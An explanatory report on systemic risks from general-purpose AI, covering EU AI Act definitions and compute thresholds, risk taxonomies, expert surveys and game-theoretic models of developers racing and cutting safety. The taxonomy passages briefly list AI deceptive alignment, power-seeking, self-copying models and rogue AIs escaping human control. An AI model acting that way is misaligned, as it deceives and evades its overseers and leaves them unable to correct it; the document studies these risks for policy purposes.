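# Systemic risks of general-purpose AI: how they are classified, managed and affected by competition between developers

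## What is systemic risk from general-purpose AI, and what does managing it involve?

A general-purpose AI model can perform many distinct tasks and be built into many different products. Large language models, which generate text and computer code, are the best-known kind. Because many products can depend on one model, a dangerous ability or hidden fault in it can cause harm across a whole society. The European Union's 2024 AI Act calls dangers of this size "systemic risks" and places duties on the companies that develop the most capable models. Researchers have compiled lists of these risks and of measures against them, and several developers have written their own safety policies. The developers also compete with one another, which can tempt them to spend less on safety.

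### Models, systems and providers

The EU AI Act distinguishes general-purpose AI models from the systems that contain them. Under *Article 3*, a general-purpose AI model shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of tasks competently, and can be built into a variety of other systems. A general-purpose AI system is the product people use, such as ChatGPT, and is based on one of these models. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatGPT as a language model (at first GPT-3.5) working with a content filter.

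"A wide range of tasks" is hard to measure, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, gives a rule of thumb in its *General FAQ*. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers of the kind computers use for decimals. Training a model with a billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, typically takes about that much computation. A model above the threshold may still be too narrow to count, and one below it may be general enough.

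The provider is the organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. Companies based outside the EU can also be providers. A firm that adapts another company's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, so most firms that adapt models are not providers.

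The EU's AI Act treats systemic risk separately from its better-known risk levels. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page sets out four levels for AI *systems*, from minimal to unacceptable. A system's level depends on its use, so software that sorts job applications is high-risk because of what employers do with it. Systemic risk belongs to *models*, and a model can pose it before anyone knows which products will use it. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares the high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and the model to a powerful jet engine, which could go into civilian or military machines.

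### The legal definition, clause by clause

Point 65 of Article 3 sets several conditions for a systemic risk. The first is that the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. Read strictly, the word "specific" excludes any harm that a small, old model could cause just as well, however widespread the harm.

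The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of the harm they do, or could foreseeably do, to fundamental rights, public security, people's health and safety, or society in general. The risk from a model with few users can therefore qualify if the foreseeable damage is grave enough, even if none has happened yet.

The last condition is that the risk "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the model's developer, through the companies that build products on the model, to the people who use those products. A flaw in the model can affect every one of those products at once.

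Recital 110, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, gives examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, easier access to chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves. It also lists conditions that influence the risk, including the model's autonomy, its access to tools, how the developer releases it, and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. The list does not name competition between developers, but it ends with "other factors", which could include it.

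In finance, systemic risk usually means that a whole financial system could collapse because its parts are connected, as when one bank fails, its lenders go unpaid, and some of them fail in turn. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) notes this difference and adopts the AI Act's broader sense, which covers large-scale harm to society whether or not one failure sets off another. Recital 110 of the Act includes the possibility of a chain reaction that affects a city or a whole field of activity, which comes close to the financial meaning, but only as one example among many. A regulator who watches only for a sudden collapse would miss many of the systemic risks from AI because, according to Uuk and colleagues, they tend to build up gradually and rarely have a single source.

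### How a model enters the class

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks (standard tests). A model is also classified this way if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

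A model's capabilities are hard to judge in advance, and the EU AI Act's *Recital 111* acknowledges that they may be better understood once the model is on the market. The Act therefore uses the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose. The count is cumulative and includes the main training run, the generation of synthetic training data, and later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each carrying out 10^15 operations a second, would need about twelve days to reach the threshold.

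A provider can contest the presumption. Under *Article 52* of the EU AI Act, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning, possibly during training, that it will meet it. With the notification, it may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, it treats the duties as having applied since the model met the threshold, so a provider cannot delay them with a weak objection.

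The Commission can also designate models that the computation count would miss. Its criteria include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Providers of other open-source models are exempt from some paperwork, but this exemption does not apply to models classed as posing systemic risk.

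The threshold had not changed by the summer of 2026. The Act requires the Commission to amend it when technology makes that necessary, and a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, is enough to do so without reopening the Act. In July 2025 Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter at the legal news service MLex, wrote that the Commission would brief member states on plans for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own firms, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed the review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. By April there was still no commitment to an update, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models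 would probably exceed the threshold within months. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended many other parts of the Act in July, did not change Article 51, which sets the threshold, and the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July still gives 10^25.

The delay affects competition as well as paperwork. The definition of high-impact capabilities changes as the most advanced models improve, but the numerical threshold has stayed the same, so it now covers many models less advanced than the few it was meant for. Raising it would spare smaller firms some costs, and would also exempt some of the leading developers' competitors from duties that the leaders would still have.

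### Risk, harm, source and measure

The EU AI Act defines risk more narrowly than everyday speech does, as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. It does not say how to combine them, which matters for rare disasters. A one-in-ten yearly chance of losing €100 million and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing €10 billion both average €10 million a year, but few governments would regard them as equally bad.

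Gipiškis and colleagues, whose catalogue is written for people drafting standards and codes, define three more terms. A harm is an event or social development that damages people, property or the environment. A risk source is an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others, and it comes before the harm in the chain of causes. A risk-management measure is anything designed to lower risk by identifying, preventing or mitigating it.

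Claude Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, can illustrate all four. According to Mondaq, people without security training could reportedly use it to find weaknesses in software and build working attacks. That ability, combined with unrestricted access, would be a risk source. The harm might be an attack that shuts down a hospital's computers and leaves patients untreated. The risk is the likelihood of such attacks together with the damage they would do. Anthropic's measure was to restrict access to vetted partners, partly to prevent misuse and partly to give defenders time to prepare.

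The terms sometimes overlap. A measure that fails can become a source of risk, as when careless vetting creates unwarranted confidence. Terminology also varies between authors. Some catalogues list as "risks" what Gipiškis and colleagues call sources, and some international standards use the term "hazards", so two lists of very different length may have much the same content.

### The risk-management cycle

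Safety engineers manage risk in a loop. They identify the sources of risk and the possible harms, analyse how likely and how severe those harms are, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, they change the product or take other measures to reduce the risk, then assess what risk remains and decide again. They keep monitoring the product after release, because use can reveal problems that testing missed, and repeat the process with the new information.

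Each step has its own difficulty. To identify risks, Gipiškis and colleagues recommend using experienced specialists and checklists, because they assume people will overlook some risks, and they warn that their own long catalogue is incomplete. Analysing the cyber example would require estimating how many attackers the model would help and how much more damage they could do with it. After Anthropic restricts access, someone has to assess the model again, because fewer attackers and fewer defenders can use it.

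Gipiškis and colleagues consider deciding whether a risk is acceptable the hardest step, because it mixes technical and moral judgement. Engineers in older industries can often look up the permitted level of risk in a standard that lawmakers have approved, but no such standard exists for the most advanced AI models. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that, under the AI Act, neither the safety team nor its management should settle the moral part alone, and that they should find out what society as a whole would accept. In practice, a company makes this decision while delay costs it money, which is a good reason to look for rules from outside.

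### From law to inspection

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test their models, including by simulated attack, and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The law does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The EU's code of practice of July 2025 supplies much of this detail for providers who choose to sign it, and it requires every signatory to assess four risks, including cyber offence. A harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, carries more legal weight because a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. A provider that follows neither the code nor a standard must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

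Companies turn these duties into a safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do if they are found. The last stage is inspection by the Commission, which since 2 August 2026 has had the power to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office, which supervises these models, sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

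### A source outside any one company

Article 55 covers systemic risks "including their sources", and testing a model cannot reveal some of these sources. Under the definition in Gipiškis and colleagues' catalogue, a source can be something that people do or fail to do, and it need not lie within one company. A development race, in which developers or states gain by being first and so are tempted to spend less time and money on safety, fits this definition. Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy of systemic risks and their sources describes a "race to the bottom" in which companies or governments put competitiveness ahead of safety.

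A provider can retrain or hold back its own model but cannot make its rivals wait. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the whole industry must slow down and asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Without a waiver, companies that agree to slow down may face claims under competition law.

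## How are systemic risks classified, and where do development races fit?

A developer that fears being overtaken may cut short the testing of its next model. Some researchers classify this pressure as a risk, some as a source of other risks, and some as one of a few main causes of catastrophe. The classification affects who, if anyone, has to address it.

### Thirteen risks and fifty sources

Uuk and colleagues asked how academic writing describes systemic risks. In May 2024 they tried two sets of search terms and kept the set that found more relevant papers. That set paired words for AI with phrases such as "catastrophic risk", "structural harm" and "societal impact". Three databases returned 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers each screened all the titles and abstracts, which left 112 documents. They checked these and included 86 in the review.

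They drew 13 categories of systemic risk from these 86. "Control" covers AI that acts against human interests, and "warfare" covers AI that makes nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological weapons more effective or more likely to fail. "Security" includes cyber warfare, arms races and instability between states. "Governance" covers regulators failing to keep up, "power" covers the concentration of power in a few hands, and "harms to non-humans" covers harm to animals and to any AI capable of suffering. The other seven are democracy, discrimination, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights, information, and irreversible change to society. Uuk and colleagues list all 13 alphabetically and do not rank them.

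They also list 50 sources that contribute to these risks, again alphabetically. The table below groups the sources by subject.

| Subject | Sources |
|---|---|
| What models can do (10) | Automate jobs; replace people in other roles; modify pathogens; persuade; carry out surveillance; serve as weapons; trade; reinforce market trends; make personal decisions; serve both good and harmful ends |
| Faults in models (6) | Incomplete or biased training data; false information; convincing deepfakes; lack of moral reasoning; weakness against manipulated inputs; opacity |
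| Goals and control (8) | Misaligned objectives; indifference to human values; deceptive alignment (a model seems to share human goals only during development); power-seeking; motivations that models develop themselves; high autonomy; limited human oversight; attempts to build AI that outthinks people |
| Use by people and institutions (6) | Uncritical trust in AI; overreliance in critical sectors; widespread persuasion tools; advertising-driven business; totalitarian regimes; terrorist access |
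| Connection and dependence (6) | Reliance on the same few models; centralised platforms; dependence on particular providers; interconnected networks; high operating speed; combined failures of regulation, management and operations |
| Recognising harm and assigning blame (5) | Harms that are hard to notice; harms that are hard to prove; many responsible parties; many interacting components; synthetic content that is hard to detect |
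| Pace and governance (3) | Development faster than regulation; unpredictable development; resistance to international law |
| Costs and conflicts in development (3) | Energy use; exploitation of workers; conflicting design objectives |
| Competition (3) | Dangerous development races; geopolitical competition for superiority; winner-take-all dynamics |

The list of sources includes both model properties that a developer can measure, such as resistance to manipulated inputs, and conditions it has little influence over, such as totalitarian regimes. Some of the 50 entries overlap, such as the ability to persuade and the widespread use of persuasion tools, so there are fewer than 50 separate causes. The risks and sources are in separate lists with no links between them, so a reader cannot look up which risks a given source contributes to.

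Uuk and colleagues say their work is preliminary. They reviewed the papers rapidly, chose their keywords after a brief, unstructured look at the literature, and included many documents that had not been peer reviewed. They also recorded what academics had written without judging whether it was plausible, so the taxonomy lists dangers that researchers have discussed without estimating how likely they are. They described the paper as a first version and said that more thorough coding was under way, but no later version seems to have appeared. The paper's public listing shows a single submission, dated 24 November 2024.

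### Races among the sources

Uuk and colleagues use "dangerous development races" for the risk that competitive pressure leads developers to neglect safety. Their entry on geopolitical competition covers rivalry between states, which could raise tensions and destabilise international relations. Their entry on "winner-take-all dynamics" covers the risk that a few companies or countries gain large economic and security advantages. These seem to be parts of one mechanism, in which the prospect of such advantages gives companies and states a reason to race, and racing gives them a reason to skimp on safety. Researchers using the taxonomy to study competition should therefore read the three entries together.

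However, arms races also appear as a risk, in the "security" category. Listing races twice is defensible, because a military race is plausibly a danger in itself. When two states rush to arm themselves with AI weapons, the danger of war may rise even if every weapon works as intended. A commercial race is dangerous mainly because of what it leads companies to do. Two companies racing to release chatbots may do no harm until one of them releases something unsafe, and in the meantime their customers may get better and cheaper products.

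### Races as a risk, and as a cause of catastrophe

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere maintain, lists racing as a risk in its own right. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) wrote *The AI Risk Repository* to reconcile the many competing lists of AI risks. By the March 2026 version of the paper, they had extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents. An update in December 2025 added nine documents and about 200 risk categories to the database (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025).

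Slattery and colleagues classify each risk by cause and by subject. The causal classification records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The subject classification has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Subdomain 6.4, "competitive dynamics", belongs to the domain of socioeconomic and environmental harm, alongside inequality, governance failure and pollution. It covers developers or "state-like actors" who rush to build and deploy AI for economic or strategic advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems".

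Competitive dynamics accounts for only 1% of the risks in the repository, although 21% of the documents mention it. Few of those documents break it down further. The figures also partly reflect which documents the repository includes. Slattery and colleagues excluded those that discussed sources of risk only in very abstract terms, so the repository may omit some accounts of racing as a general cause.

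The repository also files material from Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy and Gipiškis and colleagues' catalogue of risk sources under competitive dynamics. It therefore lists as a risk what those works list as a source of risk. Slattery co-authored the Uuk taxonomy and Uuk co-authored the repository, so this difference does not reflect a dispute between rival schools. Some of the same people classified racing differently in projects with different purposes.

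Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) give racing a much larger role in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They name four primary sources of catastrophe: malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Malicious use is an intentional cause, poor safety inside an organisation leads to accidents, and a rogue AI is an internal cause because the trouble lies in the system itself. Races are the "environmental/structural" cause because people's surroundings push them towards decisions they might otherwise avoid. The race scenario that worries Hendrycks and colleagues most is one in which military or corporate competition rushes people into handing decisions to AI systems until humans have lost control of their own affairs.

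This classification makes racing hard to overlook, but its four causes can be hard to separate. Hendrycks and colleagues call them all "proximate", meaning close to the harm, although a race usually leads to harm indirectly. It may lead a company to neglect its safety procedures, which is an organisational risk, or to release a system it cannot control, which is a rogue AI risk. An investigator who assigned each catastrophe to one of the four causes would often have to choose between the race and the failure it produced.

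Some lists of systemic risks leave out racing between developers. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), an expert survey, groups the risks mentioned in the AI Act under critical sectors, democratic processes, public health and safety, and discrimination. All four categories describe what could be damaged, so racing, which might damage any of them, has no natural place in the list. Official classifications also differ between regions. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) notes that a Chinese classification separates risks inherent in AI from risks in its applications, while the EU's code of practice names four systemic risks.

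| Work | Place of racing | Its neighbours in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Uuk and colleagues | A source of risk; arms races also count as a security risk | 49 other sources, from biased data to terrorist access |
| Slattery and colleagues | A risk, subdomain 6.4 | 23 other subdomains, from discrimination to AI welfare |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | One of four primary sources of catastrophe | Malicious use, organisational risks, rogue AIs |
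| *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* | Absent | Four areas of harm named in the AI Act |

### How experts rate the danger

Neither the Uuk taxonomy nor the MIT repository measures how likely or severe its risks are. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to fill this gap by asking 272 experts from 37 countries about the repository's 24 subdomains. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Of the experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

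For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave one set of estimates assuming business as usual and another assuming that organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. They rated only the subjects in which they claimed expertise, and 68 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics.

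The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual were:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
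| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Competitive dynamics is tied for first in severity, but three of the other risks have a higher estimated chance of catastrophe. These differences are uncertain, because the 95% interval for competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%) overlaps with the intervals for all four other risks.

The absolute numbers should be treated with more caution. Saeri and colleagues point out that their experts are not trained forecasters, and that specialists tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate prediction do. The threshold for catastrophe also covers very different events, so two experts could both have answered 16% when one had a costly financial crash in mind and the other a million deaths.

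The experts who rated racing had chosen it as one of their subjects, so they may worry about it more than others do. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick their three greatest concerns from the full list of risks, competitive dynamics was not among the five chosen most often. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%. Only nine participants reported working for a company at the frontier of AI development, so very few had first-hand experience of the race.

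With mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe falls by more than half for competitive dynamics, but by less than half for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. One expert thought it would be fairly easy for developers to reduce competitive pressure, for instance by setting up a jointly owned insurer that enforced minimum standards, but was less sure about rivalry between countries. Saeri and colleagues warn that they cannot tell whether a large reduction means that a risk is easier to treat or only that it started higher. Starting level alone does not explain the result for competitive dynamics, which started lower than the other two risks and fell at least as far.

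Another reason to read the fall carefully is that the scenario assumes companies and governments make an effort, and a race is one of the main things that could stop them. Experts may have been estimating how much danger would remain once rivals had begun to cooperate, which leaves open how hard it would be to get them to cooperate.

The comments also show experts rating causes as if they were harms. One expert raised their scores after concluding that severe scenarios often trace back to cutting corners on safety and pressure to deploy. Another counted suicides linked to chatbots, reasoning that competition encourages companies to keep users engaged regardless of the harm. An expert commenting on governance failure, a separate item in the survey, named racing as one of its effects. The same disaster could therefore contribute to the scores for racing, governance failure and dangerous capabilities.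 Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe would occur, and adding up the 24 figures would count many events more than once.

### Who is responsible, and who gets hurt

Saeri and colleagues also asked who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for addressing it. They defined responsibility as a combination of an actor's obligation to act, its ability to do so, and its part in causing the harm. For nearly all the risks, the median expert rated developers of general-purpose AI 4 or 5 out of 5 for responsibility. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored equally high on most of them. Members of the public affected by AI mostly scored 2 or 3 for responsibility, but 4 or 5 for vulnerability, as did AI users.

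*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Repository's summary of the study, describes the result as a misalignment of incentives, because those expected to prevent the harm are not the ones most exposed to it. Many industries have the same problem. In aviation, engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing failures that harm passengers most. Saeri and colleagues argue that aviation and similar industries reduce this misalignment with mandatory standards, enforcement and legal liability, and that the equivalents for AI are new or missing.

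Racing makes the gap harder to close. A developer that delays a model for further tests bears all the losses from the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people. One expert also rated regulators highly vulnerable to racing, because it strengthens companies' lobbying for deregulation and because a change of political climate can redirect a government institute's priorities. If that is right, racing could cause developers and regulators, the two groups the experts hold most responsible, to fail at the same time.

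### What the placing changes in practice

Once a danger is on a list of risks, a company knows roughly how to handle it. For cyber offence, it can give its model a set of hacking tasks, decide what score would trigger tighter access, and put a named executive in charge. It cannot test for a development race this way, because experiments on a model don't show how much its developer hurried. A company could record how many days its testers had before each release, but that number might fall because its tools improved rather than because it rushed. It also cannot see the same figures for its rivals, and if it crosses its own threshold and slows down alone, it may fall behind.

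Despite these difficulties, there is a good case for calling racing a risk. People who set priorities work from lists of risks, and each listed risk gets a score, a budget and someone responsible for it. If Saeri and colleagues had treated racing as background, their study would have had no estimate of its severity to compare with those for weapons or false information. Racing is easy to overlook when it appears as one of 50 sources in alphabetical order.

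Under the AI Act's definitions, however, a development race fits much better as a source of systemic risk than as a systemic risk itself. A race is a relationship between developers, so it is neither a harm in itself nor specific to what a model can do. The Act's duty to assess extends to sources, but that does not guarantee that anyone will assess races, since the EU code's list of sources omits them.

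Calling a development race a source of risk also draws attention to how many dangers it can increase at once. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) could lead to catastrophe by several credible and independent routes, so solving one problem would not make it safe. For example, a country might win the race with an AI that does exactly what its operators want, and those operators could still use it to dominate everyone else. The paper accepts that most of the risks exist even if only a country's adversary is racing, but adds that the country's own conduct affects whether the adversary races.

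Such a source is easy to miss when each risk is managed separately. Suppose, for illustration, that ten independent risks each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and that a race raises each chance to 1.5%. The manager of any single risk sees an increase of half a percentage point and may reasonably regard it as minor, but the chance of at least one disaster that year rises from about 9.6% to about 14%.

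On balance, "source" is the more accurate label for commercial races, and it avoids counting the same disaster twice. Public health offers a way around its practical drawback. Smoking is not a disease, and doctors record the deaths it causes under cancer or heart disease, but governments still measure how many people smoke, set targets to reduce the number and pay agencies to meet them. A regulator could do something similar for racing by collecting comparable figures from every developer on testing time, safety staff and safety spending. No single company could do this, because each sees only its own figures.

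## How does competition lead developers to neglect safety?

A regulator has good reason to collect figures on testing time only if competition shortens it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains how that could happen. Researchers have built several models of an AI race, and two of these researchers have tested a version on paid volunteers. There is less evidence from the companies themselves, and it is mixed.

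### A game with two developers

Suppose, for illustration, that two developers compete for a prize worth 100 and that a disaster leaves both with nothing. If both are careful, there is no disaster and each wins half the time, so each averages 50. If only one cuts safety, it finishes sooner and wins 80% of the time, but a fifth of those wins end in disaster. It averages 64 (80% of 80% of 100), while its careful rival wins the other 20% of the time and averages 20. If both cut safety, neither is faster, so each wins half the time. A fifth of the wins end in disaster, so each averages 40.

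| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 64 |
| **A cuts safety** | A 64, B 20 | A 40, B 40 |

If B is careful, A can raise its expected winnings from 50 to 64 by cutting safety. If B cuts safety, A can raise them from 20 to 40 by doing the same. A therefore does better by cutting safety whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both cut safety and expect 40 each, although they would expect 50 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither developer is reckless or misjudges the danger. A promise to be careful doesn't help by itself, because each developer would gain by breaking it.

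The result depends on how likely a disaster is. If between 37.5% and 60% of careless wins ended in disaster, a developer would do better to cut safety only if it expected its rival to do so. Two developers who trusted each other to be careful would therefore both be careful, but two who expected each other to cut safety would both cut it. Above 60%, a developer would do better to be careful whatever its rival did.

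These thresholds reflect only what the developers themselves could lose. If a disaster would also harm millions of other people, society would want developers to stop cutting safety at a much lower level of risk, but the developers' calculation would stay the same.

### How much safety would the winner give up?

Real developers can choose how careful to be, and more than two of them compete. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes both features in its model of *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

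A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill, so a small cut in safety can decide the race.

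Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is simplest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth *se* to the team, so its expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the chance of disaster also rises by ε in the 1/*n* of races it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*), so this is the equilibrium level of safety, or *s* = 1 if that fraction is greater than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

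They also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. In the first case weak teams take the most risk, because strong ones expect to win anyway. In the second, the strongest team always wins, and it cuts safety just enough that the runner-up gains nothing by cutting further, so a close race is a dangerous one. With µ set at 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

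| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every column, but it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to about 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

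Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and the two-developer game shows why. In that game, the loser gets nothing, just as it would after a disaster, so enmity is at its maximum. If the loser instead received 50 when there was no disaster, perhaps because the winner shared its technology, two careful developers would expect 75 each. One that cut safety alone would expect 74, so neither would gain by doing so while the other stayed careful. If they distrusted each other, however, both could still end up cutting safety.

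More surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about capabilities and, if enmity is high, least safe when they know everything about them. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which route would work. Developers today can compare their models with their rivals' on public tests, which probably puts them closer to full knowledge. That is a reason for some caution about rules that make companies publish what their models can do. It doesn't apply in the same way to publishing safety precautions, since the result concerns knowledge of capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust that an agreement would need.

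These percentages come from a simplified model and are not forecasts. The modelled race has a single prize and leaves out customers and regulators. It also assumes that a disaster hurts every firm equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. A firm that expected its own mistakes to hurt it more than they hurt its rivals would have more reason to be careful.

### When would regulation be unnecessary?

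Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams work out their best choice. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) instead use evolutionary game theory, in which developers copy whoever is doing well. Their race has a set number of steps. A safe developer pays a cost at every step, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves *s* times as fast (*s* now stands for speed). Each round brings a small income from products already on sale, and the developer that finishes first wins a large prize. With probability *p*, an unsafe developer suffers a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

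In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the income along the way. Two unsafe developers finish *s* times as fast as two safe ones, but each loses its winnings with probability *p*. As a pair, they do better by being unsafe if *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*. But unsafe behaviour spreads by imitation whenever *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*), because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If *s* is 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%.

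The thresholds divide races into three zones. When the risk of a setback is below 33%, developers cut safety and are better off for it as a group, so Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would only reduce the benefits. When the risk is above 78%, developers learn to be safe without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, they would all gain from being safe but end up unsafe, and Han and colleagues find that a short race needs regulation only in this zone. With more competitors, the middle zone grows and the top zone disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include a developer that cuts safety and wins.

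In a long race, by contrast, the prize is remote, so developers depend on the income from each round, and safe developers usually do better. Where the risk of a setback is low, developers may even be more cautious than is good for them as a group, and Han and colleagues then recommend encouraging them to take more risks. A government would therefore have to know how long the race will last and how dangerous it is before deciding whether to intervene. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* that such estimates are hard to make early on, which is one reason they prefer voluntary pledges with penalties for breaking them.

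The finding that regulation is sometimes unnecessary depends on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues average the benefits over the developers in the race. When they spread the setback among all the developers, the thresholds for short races stayed the same, but the average still left out everyone else. Under their model, developers facing a 30% risk of a setback would not need regulation. That may be sensible if the setback is a failed product, but hardly if it is a pandemic. Most victims of systemic risks would be outsiders, so the range of risks that governments can safely leave unregulated must be much smaller.

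### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a similar race with human participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company and chose in every round between safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it forward one and a half steps. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

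In each round, two safe players earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If one chose safe and the other unsafe, the safe player earned 0.6 and the unsafe player 2.4. These sums were small beside the prize of 100 units, worth £2, for whoever was ahead at the end. The winner could lose all its earnings to a setback, and the risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option. For a player who was always unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

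From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe option 58% of the time: 64% in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, in a plan they registered beforehand, that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the data did not support this. Participants' general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict unsafe choices either.

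The rules may explain part of this, because they can reward choosing the unsafe option once, even at the highest risk setting of 90%. In a nine-round game at that setting, a player who did so against a rival who never did would win the whole prize and face a risk of only 10%. That is worth about 90 units, compared with 50 for a tie.

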